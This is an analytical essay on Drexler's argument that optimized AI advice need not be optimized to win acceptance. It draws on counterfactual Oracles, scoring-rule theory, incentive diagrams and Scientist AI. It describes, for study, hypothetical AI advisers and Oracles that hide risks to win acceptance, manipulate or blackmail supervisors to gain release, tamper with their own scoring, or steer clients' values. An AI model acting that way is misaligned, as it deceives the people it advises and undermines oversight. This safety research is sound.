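# Drexler's argument that optimized advice need not be optimized to induce its acceptance

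## The worry about AI advisers and Drexler's answer

An AI adviser is a system that recommends actions to a client, the person or organization that decides whether to take them. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a long technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued that developers can make such a system very good at finding worthwhile actions without also making it good at getting clients to accept them. The argument takes up about three pages in Section 25, titled "Optimized advice need not be optimized to induce its acceptance." It follows an older discussion about whether an AI that only talks is safer than one that acts.

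### Oracles and their readers

An Oracle is an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared Oracles with "genies", which carry out a command and then wait for the next, and "sovereigns", which pursue long-range aims on their own. An Oracle seems the cautious choice. According to *Superintelligence 15* (2014), Katja Grace's reading notes on the book, Bostrom reasoned that anyone willing to keep a genie under heavy physical confinement might do better to give it less access to the world and ask it for blueprints. People can then read the blueprints before building from them.

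Bostrom did not treat the ranking as settled. Each kind of system can more or less stand in for the others. For example, the owner of a good enough Oracle can ask it how to build a genie. Even an Oracle that works as intended serves whoever uses it. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, concluded that an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous.

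Much of the danger from an Oracle lies in its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that even a box with no leaks must let them out, because the answers are the reason for having an Oracle. A capable enough system could use them to bribe or blackmail its supervisors, feign benevolence, or set off a chain of events that ends in its release. The direct evidence for this was thin. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal games in which one person plays the Oracle and another the supervisor, and in which the Oracle's player won release surprisingly often. They also count news aggregators, which feed readers stories that reinforce what they already think, as weak manipulative Oracles already in use.

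They assumed the worst case because they had no better assumption to use. In their model, at least one answer the Oracle can give leads to its release, and release earns it the maximum reward, so a reward-maximizing Oracle gives that answer. The conclusion follows immediately, but only because the model assumes the Oracle scores highest by being released.

People had argued for years over whether a question-answering system would have goals at all, most visibly in a 2012 dispute about "tool AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Grace quotes, held that an Oracle needs goals just to decide how to think, including which knowledge to acquire and which answer to choose. Even if he is right, it still matters which goals the system has. A system can search very hard for a good answer without its score depending on what the reader does next, and in Section 25 Drexler tries to explain how that could work when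 the answer is advice.

### Advice as a service

Drexler discusses Oracles in a report on a broader subject, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), which models advanced AI as many task-focused services instead of one agent with goals of its own. Rohin Shah's 2019 summary of the report defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. The stock example is a superb translation service, which might draw on deep knowledge of chemistry, history and human motives but would only turn one text into another. Developing a new service is also a task, so a large enough collection of services can in principle extend itself to cover every task, hence "comprehensive". In a 2018 talk that shares the report's title, Drexler remarked that the C in CAIS serves the same purpose as the G in AGI, artificial general intelligence. Agents such as self-driving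 cars exist in this model, but as products.

Advice is a harder case than translation, because a translation can be good without anyone's consent. Drexler concedes in the next section of the report that a system for design and planning fits the classic template of a dangerous agent, because it models the outside world, makes plans and talks to people. Yet he relies on such systems for two of his claims. He argues that leaders will have little reason to hand strategic decisions over to AI, since a system able to make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. He also argues that good advice could help a society contain rogue agents. If the advisers manipulate people, the final human choice is a formality and both claims are in doubt.

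Shah doubted that collections of services would keep up with single systems trained end to end. Even if that is right, Section 25's argument would mostly hold, because it concerns what developers score an adviser on. It would apply to one large system as well as to many small ones, provided the system has no larger aim of its own that its advice might serve.

### Scoring advice by its results

Drexler claims no novelty for the argument or its result. He writes in the preface that the report's ideas "very likely have uncited antecedents."

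In Section 25, Drexler first describes three stages that shape an adviser. Research yields components and techniques, development turns these into an adviser, and in application the adviser suggests actions for a particular situation. At each stage, a performance measure (a loss function, in machine-learning terms) determines which products are kept. An adviser has an incentive to manipulate if it can raise its score by distorting information or exploiting weaknesses in its client's judgment. Whether it can do so depends on the measure, which developers can change.

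Suppose they choose the obvious one, what happens in the world after the advice goes out. Drexler makes the case in words, but it is easier to check in symbols. Let *p*(*m*) be the chance that the client accepts message *m*, *v*(*m*) the expected value of the outcome if the client follows it, and *d* the value of whatever happens otherwise. The results objective is

$$R(m) = p(m)\,v(m) + (1 - p(m))\,d$$

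which is the same as

$$R(m) = d + p(m)\,(v(m) - d)$$

In the second form, the adviser can raise the score by finding a better plan or by making the client more likely to accept the plan it has. The higher the adviser rates its plan, the more a given increase in the chance of acceptance raises the score, and so the stronger the pressure to persuade.

Suppose an adviser has two plans to offer a client for whom carrying on as before is worth 2. Plan A is worth 10 but carries risks, and clients accept it 40% of the time when the adviser describes those risks honestly. Plan B is worth 8 and sounds reassuring, and clients accept it 90% of the time. The adviser could also recommend plan A without mentioning its risks, and clients would then accept it 90% of the time.

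| Message | Chance of acceptance | Value if followed | Results objective | Conditional objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, honest description | 40% | 10 | 5.2 | 10 |
| Plan B, honest description | 90% | 8 | 7.4 | 8 |
| Plan A, risks hidden | 90% | 10 | 9.2 | 10 |

Under the results objective, B beats the honest version of A by 7.4 to 5.2, although A is the better plan. Honest A would win only if clients accepted it more than 67.5% of the time. Quality matters surprisingly little here, since any plan that clients accept 90% of the time beats honest A if it is worth more than about 5.6.

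An adviser can recommend B without lying, and some researchers think it should. In *When Suboptimal Rules*, Elmalech and colleagues (2015) proposed that when people tend to reject the best advice because it is counterintuitive, an advising agent should weigh the chance of acceptance against the value of acceptance and deliberately offer something worse. They reported that this worked in extensive experiments in two standard advice-giving settings. A doctor who prescribes the second-best drug because patients will keep taking it reasons the same way.

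The problem is that hiding the risks of A scores 9.2 (last row of the table), more than either honest message, and the formula doesn't distinguish between fitting a plan to the client and misrepresenting the plan. Drexler expects an adviser that works for results to at least distort its accounts of costs, benefits and risks, pushing fallible clients into policies that are only supposedly optimal.

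The deceived client does best of all, with an average outcome of 9.2, if plan A is worth the 10 that the adviser estimates. But the estimate can be wrong. If the plan is really worth −20, an honest description leads to an average outcome of −6.8 and a doctored one to −17.8. The client's freedom to refuse is a check on the adviser's estimate, and the results objective rewards the adviser for removing it. Drexler adds that the standard problems of AI agents then return in full. They include perverse instantiation, where a system reaches a stated goal in a way that the person who set it would hate, and the pursuit of aims that help with almost any other aim, such as gathering resources.

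### Scoring advice on the condition that the client follows it

Drexler's alternative is to score advice by what would happen if the client took it. This conditional objective is simply

$$C(m) = v(m)$$

The conditional objective leaves out the chance of acceptance. Drexler justifies this by noting that the expected value of an outcome given an action does not depend on how probable the action is. A lottery ticket's expected winnings, for example, are the same whether the buyer gets one every week or once in a lifetime. In the example of the two plans, raising the acceptance of plan A from 40% to 90% adds 4 points under the results objective and nothing under the conditional one. Plan A now scores 10 and plan B scores 8, and the adviser has no incentive to oversell either.

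But the honest description of A and the doctored one tie at 10. Drexler accurately calls this kind of advice "neutral", because the objective no longer rewards manipulation but doesn't reward honesty either. Something else has to determine which description the adviser gives. Even the tie assumes that clients would carry out the plan equally well under both descriptions. A client who never heard about the risks may not prepare for them, which lowers *v* and gives honesty a small advantage. But a client who did hear about them may carry out the plan so timidly that the doctored description scores higher. Later in the report, Drexler cites Section 25 for the claim that advice "can be objective, rather than manipulative." That may be true, but the argument from conditional expectations shows only that one particular reward for manipulation is gone.

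The conditional objective also makes the adviser less useful. It leads the adviser to recommend A, which 60% of clients turn down, so the average outcome is 5.2, whereas recommending B would have produced 7.4. There is no limit to how large this gap can be. A plan worth 12 that one client in a hundred would accept scores higher than A or B on this objective, but recommending it produces an average outcome of 2.1, barely better than saying nothing.

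Armstrong and O'Rourke had already separated persuasion from reward in a different way, with a design they called the counterfactual Oracle. On a small random share of occasions, nobody reads the Oracle's answer. Once the truth is known, an automatic system rewards the Oracle according to how close that answer was. On all other occasions, people read the answer and the Oracle gets no reward. Influencing readers therefore cannot increase its reward.

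They tried this in a small simulation, training a neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Those profits changed when investors saw the forecast, so a company on course to make 6 would make 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero on the hidden forecasts but stayed above zero on the public ones, because it had learned to predict what the companies would make if investors saw no forecast.

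An Oracle that predicts what happens when its answer stays hidden is usually poorly suited to giving advice. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking it whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone actually tries the treatment when the answer is hidden. Drexler's objective suits advice better because it assesses what happens when the client reads the advice and accepts it. But when a client rejects the advice, developers still have to work out what would have happened if the client had accepted it.

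### Options for the client to choose from

So far the adviser has sent one recommendation, scored by a single number. Drexler thinks clients will usually want several options instead, with the projected costs, benefits and risks of each, because human preferences do not reduce to a known or even consistent utility function (a formula that scores every outcome). Each option should be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative is at least as good on every count and better on at least one. Plans A and B can both be included, because A has a larger gain but also a larger risk. A plan with the same cost and risk as B but a smaller gain would be excluded.

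In the 2018 talk, Drexler chose a deliberately uncomfortable example, a military command using AI for strategic planning. He said its leaders would not give up their power, and "they don't want a system guessing what they want." They would ask for high-quality plans that trade off the effect on opposing forces against civilian deaths and international opinion, and then choose among them, since strategy unfolds slowly enough to leave time for that. The report adds that a leader in a hurry could still scan a list of good options and choose by instinct.

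Offering more than one option also reduces the problem of good advice that nobody takes. Suppose the adviser describes both plans honestly, 40% of clients take A, and the rest consider B as if they had never heard of A. The average outcome is then 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 7.4, or 8.44, which is better than recommending B alone and close to the 9.2 that deception brings. These assumptions are optimistic, since people who refuse one plan may be wary of plans in general, and some who would have accepted A will prefer B once they see it. Still, an adviser that can suggest more than one plan seems able to achieve honestly much of what the results objective gains by hiding the risks of A.

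Drexler concludes that, when outcomes are conditioned on acceptance, only the AI's competence will limit the quality of its assessments, "undistorted by a conflicting objective to manipulate clients' choices among alternatives." This conclusion is slightly too strong. The client relies on the AI's descriptions of cost and risk as well as on the plans themselves, and the conditional objective by itself scores honest and doctored descriptions equally.

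### The limits Drexler sets

Drexler does not promise in Section 25 that the options will be good. He says in a parenthesis that avoiding perverse options depends on the quality of the options and their assessment, and points to another part of the report, on models trained to predict what people would approve or disapprove of. A plan that does terrible things the client has not thought to ask about can score very well under *v* if *v* leaves those things out.

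Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, raised a version of this worry in the discussion under Shah's summary. Dai was questioning the report's planning services in general, and Section 25 did not come up. Dai asked why being bounded would stop a planning service from answering a request for a cancer cure with a plan that ends in human extinction and includes deceiving the people who might interfere. Shah answered that the deception would be "one level up", a step in the plan rather than something the service itself was doing. Shah thought this made the deception easier to find and fix, but couldn't say quite why. Dai accepted that a person who reads the plan can reject it, but imagined a builder in a hurry who strips out the part written for human readers and feeds the plan straight to machines.

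Drexler's argument applies only to what the adviser tells the client. An adviser can describe a plan with complete candor even when the plan is full of manipulation aimed at third parties, so preventing that manipulation still depends on someone reading the plan and objecting.

Drexler gives more space to competition than to any other limit of his argument. He writes that if rival developers measure success by demand for what their systems produce, their incentives are perverse, because the most appealing advice will often be harmful, just as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false. He thought competition already favored strongly manipulative systems and would continue to unless something counteracted it. Developers can therefore build an adviser with no incentive to win acceptance and still lose the market to one designed to win it. Drexler expected the leading concern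 to be people who use AI to deceive on a large scale for profit and power, rather than the AI systems themselves. He thought effective countermeasures would also need AI able to reach large audiences.

In 2023 Drexler reviewed the report in light of large language models and restated Section 25 slightly more cautiously. He had written in 2019 that conditioning on acceptance leaves no value in manipulating clients, but now wrote that it "could avoid this incentive". He kept the warning about competition. He judged that the scenarios considered in Section 25 had not yet occurred, and his only new remark was about the potential value of diverse advisers that do not collude.

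This brief remark is relevant to the tie between the honest and the doctored plan A. Elsewhere in the update, Drexler describes arrangements in which some systems compete to propose solutions while others, with no memory of earlier rounds, compete to find flaws or misleading claims in the proposals. Such a critic would raise its score by pointing out the risks that the adviser had hidden. But developers would have to choose carefully how to score the critic. If they reward it whenever the client rejects the plan, it gains by exaggerating the risks, which would mislead the client in the opposite direction.

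## Scoring advice by what happens when it is followed

Drexler's premise is that an outcome's expected value given an action does not depend on how probable the action is. This holds for a lottery ticket because nothing about the buyer affects the draw. It can fail for advice, because facts about a client often affect both whether they take the advice and how well it works.

### Which clients say yes

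An adviser might recommend an operation that is worth 10 to half the patients and 2 to the other half, who are frail. Refusing it is worth 0. If everyone accepts, the average result is 6. Now suppose the adviser rewrites its message so that it frightens off all the frail patients, while the rest still accept. The average among patients who accept rises to 10, but the average over all patients falls to 5 because the frail patients lose a small benefit.

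"The value of the outcome if the client accepts" can therefore mean two things. Developers can observe the clients who did accept and average their results, or they can suppose that every client accepts, including those who would really refuse, and ask what would follow. Drexler's premise holds for supposing, where the operation is worth 6 under either message. It can fail for observing. If *a* is each patient's chance of accepting, *v* the value of the operation to that patient, and *p* and *v̄* the averages of the two, then

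$$\text{average among those who accept} = \bar v + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a, v)}{p}$$

The covariance is positive when the patients who gain most are also the most likely to accept. With the frightening message, the covariance is 2 and the acceptance rate is one half, so dividing the first by the second adds 4 points to the score. The adviser gets these points because its message leads the patients who would have lowered its average to reject the advice.

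Driving patients away is sometimes right. If the operation harmed the frail and was worth −2 to them, the frightening message would raise the average over all patients from 4 to 5. But the average among those who accept would again be 10, so this score is the same whether the adviser protects frail patients or deprives them of something useful.

Developers can reduce the problem by comparing patients of similar age and health. This works only if the records contain everything that affects both the patient's choice and the result. A patient who refuses because of unrecorded symptoms will still distort the comparison.

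### Learning from accepted cases

Even if all clients are alike, an adviser has to learn from cases, and nobody sees what a rejected plan would have done. One solution is to train only on the cases where clients accepted, but with some training methods this restores the reward for persuasion that the conditional objective was supposed to remove.

Take the earlier choice between plan A, worth 10 and accepted by 40% of clients, and plan B, worth 8 and accepted by 90%. Suppose that each time a client accepts a message, training strengthens the adviser's tendency to send it, in proportion to the result. Each message then gains *p*·*v* on average every time the adviser sends it. Plan B gains 7.2, plan A gains 4, and plan A with its risks hidden gains 9. The results objective would give the same scores if refusal were worth nothing, so leaving out the rejected cases has the same effect as scoring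 them as zero.

Zero is an arbitrary point on the scale, and moving it can change the ranking. If developers subtract 7 from every result before training, the honest version of A gains 1.2 and B gains 0.9, so the better plan scores higher. But the version of A that hides its risks gains 2.7, because when the adjusted result is positive, a message that persuades more clients to take the same plan gains more.

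Other methods avoid this. For example, a system that averages the results of accepted cases for each message will estimate 10 for A and 8 for B, however often clients accept them. It is still exposed to the problem of the frail patients.

A standard correction is also available: divide each accepted result by its chance of acceptance. Plan A then earns 25 in 40% of cases and plan B about 8.9 in 90% of cases, so the averages return to 10 and 8. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014), Chen, Kash and colleagues use the same correction to pay forecasters when a decision maker picks among options at random. They compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who can grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions least likely to be graded unless those questions count for correspondingly more.

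But a decision maker who draws an option at random knows the odds, whereas developers have to estimate a client's chance of accepting. Errors in that estimate can greatly raise the adviser's score. If the adviser finds that hiding the risks of plan A raises acceptance to 90%, and the developers still assume 40%, each acceptance scores 25 and the average is 22.5, compared with 9.2 for hiding the risks under the results objective.

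Rarely accepted plans cause a different problem, because their value takes many tries to estimate. If a plan is worth 12 and one client in a hundred accepts it, its corrected score is 1,200 once in a hundred tries and zero otherwise. Developers would need about 14,000 tries to estimate its value with a standard error of 1. If nobody ever accepts a plan, the correction cannot recover its value.

The frail patients also need a finer correction. Dividing by the overall acceptance rate of one half makes each accepted operation count for 20, so the average is again an inflated 10. Developers need a separate acceptance rate for each kind of patient, and the rate for the frail is zero. If even a tenth of the frail accepted, each of their operations would count for 20 and the average would correctly be 6.

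### Forecasts that nobody tests

Economists and computer scientists have studied the closely related problem of how to pay an expert whose forecasts inform a decision. A scoring rule is a formula that pays a forecaster according to the forecast and the outcome. It is proper if an honest forecast has the best expected score, and strictly proper if any other forecast has a lower one. These rules work for forecasts of tomorrow's weather, but they can fail when the forecast affects which outcome people observe.

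In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the results of each option, the decision maker takes the one that looks best, and bets on the others are void. Othman and Sandholm pointed out in 2010 that this can reward a false forecast.

Suppose option A succeeds with probability 0.6 and option B with probability 0.05. A client pays an expert more for a lower squared error, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. An honest forecast *q* has an expected error of *q*(1 − *q*). If the expert is honest about both options, the client picks A and the expected error is 0.24. If the expert calls A hopeless and is honest about B, the client picks B and the expected error is 0.0475. The lie cuts the client's chance of success from 60% to 5%, and the scoring doesn't detect it because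 only the honest forecast for B can be checked against a result.

The expert in this example has no stake in the client's success and earns nothing for being persuasive. The incentive to mislead comes entirely from a reward for accuracy. This poses a difficulty for Drexler's idea of a menu of options with projected costs, benefits and risks. Developers who want accurate projections will naturally compare them with what happened, but they can do so only for the option the client took. The adviser then has an incentive to steer clients toward options whose results are easy to predict.

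The adviser may also steer people toward options about which it has new information. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager choosing between two software developers. Market prices imply a 60% chance that the first would finish on time and an 80% chance for the second. A trader who thinks the first figure should be 70%, and agrees with the second, can profit only by correcting the first, and only if the manager hires that developer. To get the first developer hired, the trader pretends that the second, who is the better candidate, is incompetent.

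The paper also proves that honesty can be made strictly best only if the decision maker gives every option some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts are. Dividing each score by the probability with which the chosen option was selected is then enough. The guarantee covers each forecast taken by itself, so a trader who plans to trade again later may still gain by misleading the others.

In the squared-error example, a client could commit to taking the worse-looking option 1% of the time. An honest expert's expected penalty is then 0.24 + 0.0475, or 0.2875. An expert who calls A hopeless has an expected penalty of 0.6475, because the client sometimes tries A anyway and the penalty for the error is then multiplied by 100.

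To keep the experts honest, the client must occasionally do something that the advice says is a mistake. As the probability of doing so approaches zero, the maximum payment to the experts grows without limit. In the 2014 paper, Chen and colleagues extended the result to a single expert whose forecast directly determines the decision. They found technical exceptions only at isolated forecasts, and consider these unlikely to matter in practice. They add that a promise to risk a bad option may not be credible. A hospital might agree to choose at random between two promising treatments, but it is unlikely to agree to choose that way between a promising treatment and one that its adviser calls useless.

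*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) examines the same problem in AI. Asking for a separate prediction for each possible action removes one way that predictions influence outcomes, but a predictor can still affect which action people choose by misreporting some of its predictions. The paper proposes zero-sum competition between predictors. A predictor then gains no advantage from an action just because its outcome is easy to predict, since an equally capable rival would predict it just as well.

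### Paying for a recommendation

The client no longer needs to choose at random if the expert only has to recommend an action. For decisions with one good and one bad outcome, Othman and Sandholm had found scoring rules that lead the expert to get the best action chosen and to report its likely results honestly, though the forecasts for the other actions may still be false. Chen and colleagues showed in 2014 that a client can reward the right recommendation if and only if a suitable convex function of the outcome probabilities can represent the client's preferences. This includes every client who maximizes expected value. The simplest method is to pay the expert a percentage of the profit.

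In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer asked how much else such a client could learn from the expert. In their model, the expert recommends an action and predicts its results, and the client always follows the recommendation. They proved that if the payment gives the expert no incentive to recommend a bad action, it can strictly reward honesty about only one feature of the results, their expected utility. It cannot also strictly reward an honest report of the variance or of the probability of a particular disaster.

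This is because rewarding accuracy about anything else makes predictable actions more attractive. Suppose the best action leads to one of ten outcomes with equal probability, and another action is certain to lead to a bad outcome. Under a common quadratic scoring rule, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.1 for the best action and 1 for the bad one.

If the honest and doctored descriptions of plan A imply the same expected value, then under Oesterheld and Conitzer's assumptions no proper payment based on the outcome can favor the honest account of the risks.

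They also showed that every proper payment in their model amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the client's project. If the client offers shares at a range of prices, the expert will buy until the price exceeds what a share is worth, which reveals the project's expected value.

But the client in this model never refuses. If the client can refuse, an expert who owns a share is paid according to what actually happens, and so has the results objective. The share therefore rewards the expert for overselling advice to a hesitant client, even though it keeps the expert honest with an obedient one. The results objective and the conditional objective agree only if every message is certain to be accepted, which leaves the client no freedom to choose.

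### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid the problem of influence differently, by rewarding their counterfactual Oracle only on the random occasions when nobody reads its answer. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a similar training procedure in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. In his procedure, the training cases are chosen after the system has answered, so a system that cannot predict the choice cannot behave well only on those cases.

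Wei Dai made the connection in September 2019, in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. Dai thought the design amounted to ordinary training on labeled examples, provided that the Oracle's answer cannot influence the label. But Dai called it "wrong or misleading" to describe the design as safe. The training might produce a system that pursues something other than a good score on the current question, or one that expects a hostile party to take over the scoring and answers to suit that party.

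In the discussion that followed, Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected that a physical machine computes the score, and that a capable enough Oracle would look for ways to tamper with that machine. Dai replied that the risk seemed much smaller if the machine only measured the distance between a stored answer and an independently produced label. But Dai conceded that a system that tries to be accurate and one that tries to make the machine record a high score will behave identically in training as long as neither gets a chance to cheat. Telling them apart would require some way of looking inside the systems.

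Another participant worried that several groups might each run an Oracle of this kind. When one group hides its Oracle's answer, people still read the other Oracles' answers, so the Oracles could learn from one another's influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke had anticipated part of this, warning users not to put a hidden question to a second Oracle. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers asking a model to predict a world in which nobody sees its predictions. It concludes that this world probably has to contain no powerful AI systems at all, since the model's influence might otherwise return through them.

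Most of these objections concern very capable systems. Advice causes problems for the design even in much less capable ones, because someone has to try the recommended action even when the answer stays hidden. If the options are already on a list, the client could choose among them at random on the hidden occasions, which Chen and colleagues' theorem also requires. If the adviser has invented a new plan, people cannot carry it out without reading it. A machine could, but letting it carry out unread plans removes the main reason for using an Oracle.

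Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth Oracle, copes better with advice. It can only choose from a short list of safe answers. In their example, a funder deciding which research project to support backs both the Oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then rewards the Oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. Because the Oracle can only name a project, it has little opportunity to oversell it, but it also can't explain the risks.

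### Training for accurate prediction alone

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops a design called Scientist AI, which takes clients out of the training altogether. Its central component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true given a fixed body of evidence. The evidence separates facts from claims, so a document asserting something counts as evidence that someone asserted it. Training is "consequence-invariant", meaning that nothing the Predictor causes after deployment affects its score.

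This removes several of the incentives described above. No client accepts or rejects anything during training, so advice cannot score higher by being persuasive. The Predictor also cannot improve its score by calling a good option hopeless, because its forecast doesn't affect which data the developers score it against.

Bengio and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They argue that a Predictor could do serious harm only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many questions, which nothing in the training rewards. The proof assumes that such Predictors are rare to begin with, an assumption they support with further arguments. They give requirements for the step that separates facts from claims, but no finished algorithm.

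The safety argument does not cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. If only sturdy patients had the operation in the past and the records don't include frailty, the Predictor may estimate the operation's value at 10 for everyone, including frail patients. The Predictor is still better than an adviser with an incentive to frighten frail patients away, because it gains nothing by making the records more lopsided.

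In Scientist AI, separate software (the "scaffold") proposes actions and queries the Predictor about them. The Predictor doesn't devise plans by itself. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a scaffold proposes a software patch, and the system compares the predicted consequences with preset safety thresholds before allowing it. An adviser could work the same way, with the scaffold collecting plans and the Predictor estimating what each would achieve.

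Whether such an adviser manipulates clients then depends on what the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate. If the Predictor estimates what would happen if the client followed plan A, its output is 10. If the scaffold instead requests an estimate of what would happen after each possible message, an equally honest Predictor will output 5.2 for the candid description of plan A and 9.2 for the one that hides the risks. A scaffold that picks the message with the highest number will send the deceptive one, unless its safety checks catch it.

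## Ways advice can steer people without being rewarded for acceptance

Suppose developers solve these measurement problems, so that the adviser gets no reward for persuading the client to accept advice. The client still reads the advice, which may change more than one decision. Some of these changes can raise the adviser's score, and others can happen without raising it.

### Tracing paths from the advice to the score

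Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, devised a test for incentives that developers can carry out on a diagram. A causal influence diagram shows a system's decision, its score and the relevant facts about the world, with an arrow from each item to whatever it directly affects. The system can have an incentive to control some fact *X* only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to *X* and on to the score. In their formal definition, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

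$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

Here *U* is the score, and *U* with the subscript is the score if only *X* changed to the value it would have had under a different decision *d*. Everitt and colleagues proved that there is no incentive without a path. A path shows only that an incentive is possible, and the diagram can't show how strong it would be.

Their main example is a system that recommends posts and scores a point for each click. Posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks, so the system may have an incentive to make people's opinions more extreme if that makes their clicks easier to predict. They propose rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The system then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, provided the model does not reflect the effects of earlier posts.

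Under the results objective, the adviser's message can affect the score by changing whether the client accepts the advice, and therefore the outcome. Drexler's conditional objective removes this effect because developers calculate the score as if the client had accepted, whatever the message was. The test supports Drexler on acceptance itself.

An adviser scored on a plan's value given acceptance can also have an incentive to persuade clients who have already accepted, because many plans take months and clients can quit partway. Suppose a plan is worth 10 to clients who finish it and 2 to those who quit, and half of them finish after an honest description. The plan's value given acceptance is then 6. If the adviser makes quitting seem shameful and 80% finish, the value rises to 8.4. Developers can remove this incentive by scoring the plan as if every client finished it, but they then have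 to estimate what finishing would have done for those who quit.

Advice can also steer people when the adviser's score depends on how clients rate the results. Suppose clients rate a plan at its true value plus half of any pleasant surprise. Plan A from the earlier example, worth 10, gets a rating of 10 if clients expect 10, and 12 if the adviser leads them to expect only 6. Underselling a plan makes clients less likely to accept it, which would lower the adviser's score under the results objective. The conditional objective doesn't penalize this, so the adviser has an incentive to be too pessimistic. Developers can avoid this by measuring outcomes such as money or blood pressure directly, but it is hard to judge whether a career change was a good idea without asking the person who made it.

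### Influence without an incentive

A system can also change things that do not affect its score. Everitt and colleagues do not count such side effects as incentives, even if every optimal policy produces them.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turned the diagrams into a training method that removes chosen paths. Developers first mark part of the world as "delicate", meaning it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They then score each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action, so the system cannot gain by changing it.

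In a small demonstration, an agent tried to reach an ice cream before it melted. The long way earned 1 point and the short way 10, but a person standing next to a river blocked the short way. An ordinary agent pushed the person into the river and took the short way. Farquhar and colleagues treated the person's position as delicate and scored each action as if the person were still on the path. Pushing then gained nothing, so the agent went the long way. If the person ended up in the river by accident, the agent took the short way.

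Drexler's objective is similar. It treats the client's decision as the delicate part but fixes it at "yes" instead of at a default. A default could be useful here. Developers could score each plan using the acceptance rate that a plain, complete description of it would get. The adviser then couldn't raise its score by wording a plan to win acceptance, but it could still do so by choosing a plan that clients are more likely to accept. Plan A would score 5.2 whether or not the adviser hid its risks, and plan B, which is less valuable but more popular, would score 7.4, so the adviser would recommend B. A brilliant plan that almost nobody would accept would score badly, which solves one problem with the conditional objective. But the adviser would still favor plans that sound reassuring, and someone would have to estimate how clients respond to plain descriptions.

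Removing the incentive to influence people may leave much of the influence in place. Farquhar and colleagues also tried their method on simulated recommender systems whose users grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. Treating the users' preferences as delicate slowed the drift in those preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But the preferences kept drifting, and did so somewhat even when the recommendations were random. An accurate recommender changes users' preferences simply by showing them the same topics again and again.

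The method therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while influences pull them in many directions, but they concede that stability seems hard to prove. They note that when a path extends over several steps, developers usually can't determine its effect by experiment and need a simulation or further assumptions.

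### Explaining a plan

An adviser can hardly avoid changing a client's beliefs, because explanations are meant to change them. This point was central to the 2012 dispute about tool AI between Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk. Karnofsky thought the institute had neglected tool AI. His model for it was Google Maps, which plans a route and displays it for the driver to use or ignore. He thought a much more capable system could similarly score possible actions against the user's request and report the best one with its predicted consequences. It might misread the request, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick the user deliberately.

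Yudkowsky replied that much of the difficulty is in the reporting step. The full explanation of a chess computer's move is a tree of billions of possible sequences, which no person can read. If developers require the user to understand the plan, the system has to choose an explanation by predicting how the user will respond to each possible one. Informing the user then becomes hard to separate from manipulating them, because both involve searching for words that have a chosen effect on someone's mind.

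Developers also have to decide which effect to reward. A system rewarded when the user ends up with accurate predictions can earn that reward by making a prediction come true. One commenter imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system reports that death is certain and near, the patient dies by suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. The results objective, which rewards the system for good outcomes, instead gives it an incentive to tell the user something false that leads to one.

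Some commenters objected that Yudkowsky had found a danger in a few designs and dismissed a large space of others. His argument relied on planners that could do original research and write their own code, while Google Maps was already useful without doing either. Another commenter pointed out that automated theorem provers had found results that people had not, also without humanlike research.

These replies are persuasive about route planners, but they don't help Drexler much, because his report is about superintelligent advice. He would do better to argue that developers can score explanations separately from plans. For example, someone other than the adviser could write questions about a plan's costs and risks, and developers could score the explanation by how well the client answers them afterward. An adviser that hid the risks of plan A would then lose points, but it could still choose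 what to emphasize on any subject the questions left out.

### Pushing values beyond their limits

Wei Dai's 2018 argument implies that human values are not stable in the sense that path-specific objectives require. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs that are unlike their training data or designed to fool them. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of such weaknesses, and thought even well-meant AI could expose them. It might give people new powers faster than their moral development could keep up, or offer them stronger versions of today's addictive games and social media. It might also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, perhaps because someone asked for help with a moral question.

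Dai added that a system looking for what people most want could, in effect, be searching for the inputs on which their values fail. Drexler's conditional objective can reward this search. Suppose developers score each plan by how good the client would judge its result to be. The highest-scoring of thousands of plans may be the best one, or it may be the one the client most overrates. This can happen even if the adviser says nothing false.

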